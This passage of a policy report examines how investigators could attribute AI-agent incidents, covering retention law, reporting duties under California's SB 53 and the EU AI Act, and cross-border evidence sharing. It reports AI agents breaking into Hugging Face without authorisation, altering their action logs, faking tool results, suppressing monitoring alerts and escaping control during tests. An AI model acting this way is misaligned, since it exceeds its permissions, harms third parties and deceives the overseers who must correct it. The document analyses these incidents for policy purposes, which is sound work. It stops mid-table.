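The 20 million conversations would be almost useless for attribution. The sample is less than 1 percent of what OpenAI had kept, so it would very probably not include any particular attacker's session, and OpenAI has removed the details that might identify the user. An investigator instead needs a few complete transcripts from a known account. The dispute over searching matters more, because a developer that stores a year of transcripts but cannot search them for a stolen credential takes on the privacy risk without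 getting much of the benefit.

### What telephone records add

European governments have already tried making companies store everyone's records. After the 2004 Madrid and 2005 London bombings, a 2006 EU directive required telephone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications for six months to two years. The records covered who contacted whom, when, for how long and from roughly where, but not what anyone said.

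The EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive on 8 April 2014 in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim. They objected that the directive covered everybody, including people with no connection to a crime, and that it let officials see the data without prior approval from a court or another independent body.

The Court did not think the directive destroyed the essence of the right to privacy, because it gave nobody access to the content of communications. A law that made developers store every prompt would lack that defence because it would retain content, much like a law ordering telephone companies to record every call.

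Later rulings allowed narrower schemes:

- **2016, *Tele2 Sverige*:** National laws may not require general retention either, but a state may target particular groups or places to fight serious crime.
- **2020, *La Quadrature du Net*:** A state facing a serious threat to its security may order general retention for a limited time. To fight serious crime, it may require companies to keep everyone's internet addresses for a limited time, or to freeze data they already hold.
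- **2022, *SpaceNet*:** Germany's law was unlawful even though it required only four weeks of location data and ten weeks of most other records.
- **2024, a second *La Quadrature du Net* case:** France may link internet addresses to names even for minor offences, if companies store the two kinds of data separately enough that nobody can build a picture of a person's life.

The German ruling suggests that a short retention period would not be enough to make a content mandate acceptable. A rule to store every prompt for 90 days would keep data for longer than the German rule and reveal far more. A mandate to keep internet addresses is much more promising, partly because the Court recognised that they may be the only lead when somebody commits an offence online.

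In 2025, the European Commission began an impact assessment for new EU-wide retention rules and planned to decide on a proposal in 2026. Also in 2025, Germany's governing parties agreed to require companies to store internet addresses for three months, which would be just long enough for a case like Philadelphia's.

The evidence that retention helps solve crimes is weak. After Germany's constitutional court struck down an earlier retention law in March 2010, the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law examined whether the police had solved fewer crimes without it, and found no sign of a fall in national clearance rates. But a large effect on online offences could be missed in those rates, because they also count burglaries and assaults, most of which leave no internet address to look up. Investigators interviewed by the institute also described cases that had stalled.

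The Commission's own 2011 evaluation is more useful for choosing a retention period. In the countries that supplied figures, about 70 percent of the data authorities requested was no more than three months old, and about 90 percent was no more than six months old. A company that kept records for two years instead of six months would hold four times as much data to answer roughly one more request in ten. The figures may understate the need for older data, because the police seldom ask for records they know a company has deleted.

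Telephone records also differ from AI usage records because they identify both parties to a call. The equivalent record for an AI agent shows that a customer contacted the model at a certain time, but not which computers the agent then attacked, because the customer's own software usually carries out the attack. A developer that has kept only times and account names therefore can't look up which customer attacked a particular victim, whereas a telephone company could look up who had called the victim's number.

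Comparing the times of the model's answers with the times of actions in the victim's log could partly make up for this. Suppose an unrelated account has a 10 percent chance of having received an answer in the few seconds before any given moment. The chance that it received one just before each of 20 separate actions in the log is 0.1²⁰, so a false match would be very unlikely even among a billion accounts. The method would fail for a reseller's account that is busy all day, because such an account would match almost any list of times. It would also fail if the agent wrote a script and ran it hours later.

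### What happened when WHOIS went private

WHOIS, the internet's register of domain owners, raises the different question of who should be able to see identifying data that a company already has. Anyone could once use it to look up a website owner's name, postal address, email address and telephone number. In May 2018, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation came into force, ICANN, which coordinates domain names, let the companies that sell them hide most of these details. The companies still collected the data, but investigators now had to ask for it.

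Two industry groups that fight online abuse, the Anti-Phishing Working Group and M3AAWG, surveyed investigators in 2018 and 2021. In the second survey, more than 90 percent of respondents said the change made it harder to connect malicious domains to particular actors, and most said their work had become slower. The respondents had lost a tool they liked, and the surveys recorded their opinions but did not measure how many attackers escaped as a result. Recorded Future, a security company, found no rise in spam in the first 90 days. Many criminals had already been giving false names or using services that hid their identities.

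The replacement has developed slowly. ICANN launched a pilot of a central request service in November 2023, but domain sellers did not have to join, and each one decided for itself whether to disclose anything. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, went further. It requires domain sellers to verify their customers' details and to answer within 72 hours when someone with a legitimate reason makes a justified request, though they may still refuse it.

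The 72-hour deadline would suit AI account data well. A developer or cloud operator could keep a customer's name private and disclose it quickly on a proper request. Investigators would lose no access they have now, because such names have never been public. A deadline would also matter more for AI records than for WHOIS, because a domain owner's details stay on file while the domain is registered, but a developer that takes a month to answer may have deleted the transcript by then.

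Investigators most missed being able to search WHOIS freely. Someone who found one fraudulent site could search for every other domain with the same email address, which isn't possible with a service that handles one name at a time. An AI developer can run such searches on its users' accounts itself, as Anthropic did when it linked thousands of fraudulent accounts through shared payments and timing.

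WHOIS, the lookup system for domain registrations, offers little guidance on handling prompts, because a domain owner's telephone number identifies a person, while a year of someone's conversations may reveal details of their health, politics and marriage. A request that justifies disclosing a person's name should not automatically justify disclosing their conversations.

### Three designs for a mandate

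A government that wanted to require retention could choose among three main designs, or combine them.

#### Metadata only

Developers would keep the account, payment details, login addresses, model version and time of each request, perhaps for a year, and could delete the text. This design is the most likely to satisfy European judges, especially if developers stored names separately from addresses. In a case like the Mexican break-ins, investigators could use these records to identify the customer once they knew which account to look at. But metadata can rarely show whether a person directed an agent.

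Before deleting a transcript, a developer could extract a few items to keep with the metadata, such as the addresses the agent contacted and hashes of the credentials it used. A victim could then ask the developer months later to search for a stolen credential. These items would still be sensitive, since they might show that somebody's agent had visited a clinic's website.

#### High-risk use only

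Developers would keep the text as well, but only for the most capable models or the most suspicious activity. Anthropic's current terms resemble this design. However, it is hard to choose in advance what counts as high risk. Among the models in Anthropic's real-world incidents, only Mythos 5 is on its list of covered models. The list omits Opus 4.7, which broke into a company's database, Opus 4.6, which carried out the January intrusion, and Haiku 4.5, which sent the murder tip.

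A government could instead define high risk by what the agent can do. Records of an agent that can run commands on other people's machines are better candidates for longer retention than records of a chatbot that can only answer questions, however capable its model. This rule would exempt most private conversations from longer retention, but it would cover a lot of ordinary programming.

#### Preservation on request

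Developers would follow their normal deletion schedule until an investigator asked them to preserve particular records, so innocent users whose records nobody requested would lose no additional privacy. US law already lets the government require communications and remote computing companies to preserve records they hold for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while it seeks a court order. Whether an AI developer counts as such a company may depend on the service.

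To be workable, such a request has to arrive before the record expires and specify an account, a credential or a list of exact times. Hugging Face could have asked the FBI to send one to OpenAI within 30 days, but nobody at Hugging Face knew until 20 July that OpenAI was the right company. A request to every developer to freeze everything from that week would have affected users much as the 2025 order in the New York Times case did.

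A combination seems better than any of the three alone. Developers could keep metadata and the extracted items for a year and the text from agents that can act on outside systems for about 90 days, preserving that text longer if they receive a specific request. Ninety days would have been long enough for the Hugging Face incident and barely long enough for the Philadelphia one. In an incident like January's, an investigator would probably learn who the customer was but not what they had asked for.

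Zero data retention would need its own rule. Customers with strict confidentiality duties could hold the text themselves, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's new systems allow, but in storage that blocks deletion until a set date. Large cloud operators already sell such storage. These customers would keep the keys, and a court could order them to hand over a transcript.

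## Requiring developers to report serious incidents

Nobody outside a company will ask for its transcripts without knowing that something happened, even if the developer keeps them for a year. Reporting laws are supposed to fix this by making developers tell a government agency about serious incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California was the only US state with such a law in force, and state officials said it did not apply.

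### What California requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a "frontier model" using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

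The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It does not have to identify the customer or anyone who gave the model instructions. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to.

The law also does not require developers to keep the transcripts of an incident or hand them over. Its only retention rule requires a developer that redacts part of a published safety document to keep the original text for five years.

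Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. After considering the risks to trade secrets and security, the emergency office or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but the list of recipients does not include victims. From 2027, the emergency office must also give the legislature and governor an annual summary of anonymised, combined information from the reports.

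### Why the Hugging Face intrusion did not count

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the emergency office said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The office does not appear to have published its reasoning, but the definition of a critical safety incident has only four clauses:

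1. **Access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights, causing death or bodily injury.** Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The agents took credentials and datasets, and nobody was hurt.
2. **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.** A catastrophic risk is one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Nobody appears to have put the losses anywhere near that.
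3. **Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.** OpenAI lost control of its agents, but again nobody was hurt.
4. **Deception of the developer.** The model has to have used deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour do not count.

The intrusion falls short of the second clause only in scale. The law also limits catastrophic risks to certain kinds of conduct, and the intrusion fits two of them well: a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight", and a model evading its developer's control.

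The fourth clause is much less clear, because it does not require anyone to have been harmed. OpenAI's agents altered some of their action logs and faked tool results. The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because ExploitGym tested whether models could exploit software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2025), the office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, described a reportable case in which a developer catches a model lying about its safeguards "during routine testing" and the lie materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

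The hard part is deciding whether the agents' deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Their intrusion into another company went on for days without their developer noticing, which seems relevant to the chance of a billion-dollar attack. OpenAI could reply that nothing the agents did came close to such an attack. The law does not explain how to measure the increase in risk.

Snow's answer therefore seems right on the first three clauses but premature on the fourth, because METR published its findings about the faked results in late August, more than two weeks after the hearing. In September, the emergency office told the news site Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents. This is true, but it does not answer the question about deception.

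The requirement for actual harm came late. A California Assembly analysis of the bill lists an amendment that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. After the legislature passed it, Wiener's office still described reportable incidents as including "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control". Anyone who relied on that summary would have expected OpenAI to file a report.

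A developer also has to answer an attribution question before it knows whether the law requires a report. An attack counts towards the second clause only if it had no meaningful human oversight, involved a weapon of mass destruction, or involved a model escaping control. People approved each stage of the GTG-1002 campaign, so the clause might not have covered it even if it had caused enormous damage. A developer that wrongly concluded that a customer had directed an attack could therefore decide in good faith not to report it.

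### The attorneys general and the proposed amendments

Several states used other powers to ask for OpenAI's records. On 3 August 2026, the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa, wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), lists 11 categories of material for OpenAI to preserve. These include everything about the intrusion, how OpenAI discovered it, the unreleased model, earlier unauthorised access by any OpenAI model, and staff complaints about safeguards. The attorneys general warned that a court could penalise OpenAI for failing to preserve the material, and asked the company to stop running tests like ExploitGym until it could show that it controlled them.

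The letter asks OpenAI to keep more useful evidence than an SB 53 report would contain, including evidence about OpenAI's own conduct that METR's investigation did not cover. It does not ask OpenAI to hand this evidence over. The letter also shows how little the states knew, since its account of the intrusion comes from news reports and the two companies' public statements.

Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). California was not among the 15 states, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

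Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but would not give details of every incident (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The company says that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

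The complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may come closer to meeting the fourth clause than the July intrusion did. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported it under SB 53, because the reports are confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

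OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face intrusion because the word "could" means that no injury or enormous loss has to occur. It would not cover the false murder tip in Philadelphia because Claude used a public form. The proposal also seems aimed at developers' own tests, so it probably would not cover attacks that customers direct.

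Incident reports under the existing law already cover whether internal use was involved, so the law's main weakness is that the level of harm required before developers must report is too high. OpenAI's proposal would fix that only for break-ins.

No bill to make the change appears to have followed by early December. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047, believes it would have covered the intrusion. He is probably right, since the bill would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including those in which a model acted on its own, even if the harm had not yet occurred. Leathley's *California lawmakers call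 for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026) describes an October hearing at which lawmakers questioned AI company executives and called for broader rules.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those used for hiring or credit scoring, and some that help run critical infrastructure. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority. The definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

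The provider normally has 15 days from becoming aware of the incident to report it. This falls to 10 days if someone dies and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. The provider must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. California has no equivalent restriction on changing the system, and one would help an investigator who wants to replay a run.

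The logging articles also apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, while Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations using them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Authorities can ask providers for the logs. Six months would be long enough for a case like Philadelphia's but slightly too short for one like Anthropic's January intrusion. In any case, a general coding agent would not normally count as high-risk.

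These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties therefore do not appear to apply yet.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duty has applied since August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine these developers.

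A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives signatories two days to send a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The report identifies the model, sets out the chain of events and analyses the cause. Signatories keep their documentation of the incident for at least five years. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused.

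If the code had covered the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI would have had to report it by 25 July, five days after learning of its own role. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption probably covers the unreleased research model behind most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case because OpenAI sells a version of it.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

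New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that an amendment signed in March brought it close to California's law but kept a shorter reporting deadline. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also requires incident reports and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. An auditor might find an incident that the developer missed or decided not to report. But MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that all three laws focus on the most severe potential harms,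 so they might not cover another incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. A 2022 federal law provides for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to be reported within 72 hours, but it puts the duty on the victim, who often does not know whose model was involved. The federal government's voluntary agreements with developers mainly concern testing models. OpenAI says it has created its own framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, but it can change that framework at any time.

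The federal government has instead opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Congress rejected one proposed ban on state AI rules, but KPMG (2026) warns that the administration may still challenge some state laws under an executive order. If an equally strict federal reporting rule is ever adopted, SB 53 allows the emergency office to designate it and accept compliance with it instead.

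| Law | Trigger | Deadline and recipient | Required content | Underlying records | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic loss; some deception of the developer | 15 days, to the emergency office; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are at risk | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether use was internal | No duty to keep or hand over transcripts | In force |
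| New York, RAISE Act | Much like California's | 72 hours, to an office in the state's financial regulator | Much like California's | Apparently no duty to hand over transcripts | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious harm, disruption or breach of fundamental rights rules | 2 to 15 days, to a national authority | Incident details, followed by an investigation | Logs kept at least six months; authorities can ask for them | Apparently postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
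| EU, most capable general models | Serious incidents; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code, to the AI Office | Under the code: model, chain of events, cause | Under the code: incident documentation kept five years | In force; the code is voluntary |
| US federal law | No general duty on AI developers | None | None | None | No comprehensive AI law |

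### Reports as evidence for attribution

An investigator would learn little about attribution from a California report, because a developer could describe an incident accurately in three sentences without saying whether anyone had directed the model. The EU code is better, because a proper account of the chain of events should include any instruction that led to the harm. But neither California nor the EU code requires the developer to identify the customer.

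The agency receiving a report also has to be able to question it. An emergency office is a sensible place to send a warning about danger to life, but it does not normally read AI transcripts. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have sent the reports to the attorney general instead, according to another California Assembly analysis. The attorney general can issue subpoenas, although Bonta's complaint suggests that even those may produce little. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the triage of incident reports among the choices California still has to make, and says the state must ensure that it receives enough information. One contributor to that work has since joined the emergency office, which may help the office question the reports it receives.

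A 15-day deadline is also slow compared with what companies have done voluntarily. OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it, and Anthropic announced its first three intrusions within a week of finding them. A report filed on the last permitted day would have contained less than officials could already read in the news. The deadline would matter more for a company that wanted to stay silent. It might also have led Anthropic to disclose its fourth intrusion sooner, which staff found in August and the company disclosed in September.

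New York's 72-hour deadline may not help much either if the developer has not recognised the incident, because the reporting period in these laws starts when the developer concludes that it has a reportable incident. OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged an agent on 27 June, but staff decided that the test could continue. If the flag had started a 72-hour period, officials would have heard about the problem by 30 June, more than a week before the agents took over the outside sandbox.

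The evidence may also be gone by the time a report arrives. If a developer deletes customers' transcripts after 30 days and discovers an incident on day 20, California's rule lets it report on day 35, five days after the transcript was deleted. Requiring developers to preserve the relevant records as soon as they discover an incident would solve this with little effect on other customers' privacy. The developer could then report the model and version, whether any instruction asked for the harmful step, and a hash of the preserved transcript. It could withhold the customer's name until a court ordered disclosure.

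### The case against broad duties

Before SB 53 passed, OpenAI, the Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet argued that Congress should set one national policy, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Anthropic also preferred a federal law but said that AI would advance whether or not Washington reached consensus. Conflicting state rules could force a company to work out three different definitions during an emergency, but the three state laws are now nearly identical, and MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard.

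Developers have a stronger argument about the number of reports. If OpenAI had to report every loss of control in testing, a small office in particular could overlook the serious cases among its 80 or more incidents. A government could require prompt reports only when a model reaches somebody else's system without permission, and a periodic list of the other incidents. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the emergency office summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, so developers could submit the list through the same channel.

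Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets. xAI sued over a different California law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). That objection is weaker against confidential incident reports. Still, a detailed account of how an agent broke into a company would help attackers, so the agency should at first receive only what it needs, and the developer should keep the full transcripts.

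The most difficult objection to a reporting duty is that it can punish a company like Anthropic for searching its own transcripts. A rival that never searches has nothing to report and gives prosecutors less to use against it. OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor models would partly fix this, if someone checks the monitoring. Lawmakers could also limit how a report may be used in court. Under US law, people suing for damages over a plane crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, but they can use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI incidents would let developers report early without having their reports used against them in court, while keeping the transcripts available as evidence.

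## Sharing usage evidence across borders

A reporting law affects only companies that a government can fine or sue, and the developer whose records an investigator needs may be in another country. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Schneier asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and predicted that the result would be an international crisis.

Suppose that a developer in Hangzhou had been testing its model's hacking skills when the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, and that everything else had happened as it did in July 2026.

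### What each side would hold

By 20 July, Hugging Face would have had its platform logs, the logs it recovered from the sandbox, and the name of one of the developer's servers. The FBI could have obtained a court order for Modal's records of the IP addresses that had connected to the sandbox. If some of those addresses belonged to machines that the developer rented from an American cloud operator, another order could have covered the operator's records, even if the operator stored them in Singapore. American investigators might well have identified the developer without help from China.

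Officials in Washington would not have known whether anyone had ordered the attack, because the transcripts, test instructions and staff messages would all have been in Hangzhou. Many would have suspected an order, because China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to assist the intelligence services.

Hugging Face's logs contained some evidence against that suspicion. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests. A spy with the same access would probably have taken something more valuable. American officials could have checked this without trusting anyone in China, though a sceptic might have called the test a cover story.

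If the roles were reversed and OpenAI's agents broke into ModelScope, a Chinese site much like Hugging Face, Chinese police would have ModelScope's logs and perhaps the name of OpenAI's server. They would find it harder to trace the agents' route, because Modal and the largest cloud operators are American. They would depend on the United States for nearly all other evidence.

### The legal routes

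The traditional way to get evidence from another country is mutual legal assistance. A prosecutor sends a request to their own justice ministry, which passes it to its foreign counterpart. Officials there check it against their own law and, if necessary, ask a court to order the company holding the records to hand them over.

The United States and China have had an agreement of this kind since 2001. It can work when both governments want the same suspects. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the two countries' police had recently solved several drug cases together and arrested dozens of people. But either side may refuse a request that would harm its sovereignty or security, and a government accused of hacking has an obvious reason to refuse.

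The process is also slow. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama found that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. At that pace, if a developer deleted customer transcripts after 30 days, they would be gone about nine months before the request was answered.

Governments have since created faster routes, mostly among allies.

| Route | What it offers | Position in December 2026 | Use between the US and China |
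|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Any kind of evidence, often after many months | US–China agreement in force since 2001 | Available, but either side can refuse |
| US CLOUD Act, 2018 | US orders for data that providers control abroad; agreements that let partners' police go directly to US companies | Agreements in force with the UK and Australia | No agreement with China |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Orders sent directly to providers that serve the EU, with 10 days to answer, or 8 hours in an emergency | Applies since 18 August 2026 | None directly |
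| Second protocol to the Budapest Convention | Direct requests for subscribers' details; faster help in emergencies | Apparently still short of the five ratifications it needs | None, since China is outside the convention |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Cooperation on electronic evidence, with contact points open day and night | Open for signature since October 2025; apparently short of 40 ratifications | China has signed; the US apparently has not |

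Even between allies, these routes are better suited to investigating customers' crimes than developers' accidents. British police could use a CLOUD Act agreement to get a British hacker's conversations with ChatGPT, but not OpenAI's records of its own tests, because they may not target an American person or company under the agreement. The EU regulation covers data about services that companies provide to users, so it probably does not cover internal tests either. It might not cover every AI service, because it applies mainly to communications services and to those that store or process users' data.

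All five routes also depend on a criminal investigation, and an autonomous action may not be a crime. Schneier asked why nobody had charged OpenAI under the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compared the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet. A court convicted the worm's creator, who had released it deliberately. The Act mostly punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without permission. If nobody at the Hangzhou developer intended the intrusion, the two countries might have no offence to cooperate on, but American investigators would need the transcripts to find out whether anyone did.

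### What the law forbids

China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or police force without the government's approval. Fines can reach 5 million yuan, or about $700,000. A 2018 law on criminal assistance has a similar rule for evidence. The Hangzhou developer therefore could not lawfully have answered an FBI request without government approval, even if the developer was innocent.

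The Data Security Law's ban does not mention foreign companies. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the agents by messaging each other directly, without involving a court. A Chinese developer might have been able to do the same, but because Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, a cautious lawyer would have asked officials first. The transcripts would also have described the undisclosed software flaw that the agents used to escape, and China's 2021 rules on software flaws forbid giving details of such a flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker.

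OpenAI would have had more freedom in the reversed case. US law generally prevents communications and storage companies from giving a customer's messages to a foreign government without an American court order. No customer took part in OpenAI's test, so the company could have volunteered most of its own records unless the US government objected. If a customer had directed the attack, OpenAI would have needed to be much more careful.

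European law adds another limit when the records contain personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company can normally send such data abroad in response to a foreign court's order only if the order rests on an international agreement or the company has another legal ground for the transfer. Transfers to China are especially risky for companies. In 2025, Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, partly for failing to protect European users' data from access by staff in China.

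### The incident channel of 2026

The United States and China took their first step towards a channel for AI incidents before the Hugging Face attack. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed a protocol for keeping criminals and other non-state groups away from the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026).

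On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes it as a way to notify the other side of AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US kept chip export controls out of the proposal.

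The two governments announced an agreement less than a week later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' versions of the announcement, which are almost identical. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. China's version used "AI" instead. The governments also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

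Neither version mentions usage records or defines an incident. Neither specifies who would operate the channel, how quickly the other side must reply, or whether companies would take part. On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described the channel as a direct way for the countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He does not appear to have promised any exchange of evidence.

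Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Neither government appears to have published rules for the channel since.

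Under the published wording, the two governments could send usage records through the channel but wouldn't have to. The channel could help with China's legal restrictions, because a government that sends the records itself has presumably approved the transfer. American officials would still need a lawful way to get a customer's conversations from a developer.

An alert system also works only if somebody knows of something to report. OpenAI did not learn of its agents' attack until a week after it ended, so a duty to warn would have produced no alert before then. A question from the victim's government would have been more useful. In the hypothetical, American officials could have sent the server's name to Beijing as soon as Hugging Face found it.

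Sharing evidence across borders also depends on officials in the other country answering the call. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, according to the Pentagon. Chinese officials might be just as reluctant to take a call about a Chinese model in an American company's network before they knew what had happened.

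### Reasons to withhold evidence

Developers would have commercial reasons to refuse even if the law allowed them to share. Transcripts reveal what an unreleased model can do, and a rival could train on its reasoning traces. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of using American models in this way. Those agencies would be unlikely to want OpenAI to send Beijing more than a thousand full transcripts that same month. A developer that explained how it found an attack would also show future attackers what to avoid.

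Sharing the records could endanger any customer involved. A government might describe a critic as a hacker and ask for their name, login addresses and conversations. The UN convention lets governments refuse a request if they have good reason to think it is meant to punish somebody for their political opinions, but a developer answering informally might not recognise such a request. It would be safer for the developer to discuss the model's actions first and let a court decide whether to disclose the customer's identity.

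The hardest problem is getting the other side to believe the evidence. A developer's admission that its model acted autonomously is much less convincing than usual when the alternative explanation is that a government ordered the attack, because an accident is easier to excuse.

Suppose American officials think there is a 30 percent chance that the Chinese state ordered the intrusion. The developer says it was an accident, which it would say 90 percent of the time if it was an accident and 80 percent of the time if the state ordered it. The officials' estimate should fall only to about 28 percent. If the developer also hands over transcripts that match Hugging Face's logs, and a guilty developer could do this only 10 percent of the time, their estimate should fall to about 5 percent.

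American investigators could make forgery harder by withholding part of Hugging Face's logs, as police withhold details of a crime to test a confession. A developer inventing transcripts would not know which actions to include. But even a genuine transcript could not rule out an order, because an intelligence officer might have asked the developer to leave the sandbox open and let the agents act on their own. The agents would then have produced the same transcript as in an accident. If a guilty developer could therefore produce matching transcripts half the time, the officials' suspicion should fall only to about 19 percent.

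Chinese officials would have similar doubts about American evidence. An August commentary from a channel run by China's state broadcaster, translated by the newsletter ChinaTalk, portrayed Anthropic as a tool of Washington. It called for a definition of a safety threat "that both sides can accept", instead of declarations by one country or company. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, wanted official accounts of AI incidents to separate confirmed facts from speculation, because anyone can now use AI to generate a professional-looking technical analysis.

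Still, the reaction to the real incident was encouraging. OpenAI and the investigators from METR and Redwood Research published their reports in Chinese. Three days later, the newspaper of China's science ministry drew heavily on them and accepted that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. That conclusion was easier to accept because the victim was American and the findings embarrassed an American company. A report that excused OpenAI for breaking into a Chinese site would probably have met much more suspicion.

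### Three ways to share less

The two sides could settle some of these questions without exchanging full usage records.

| Method | What it would have shown in the hypothetical | What would have remained uncertain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
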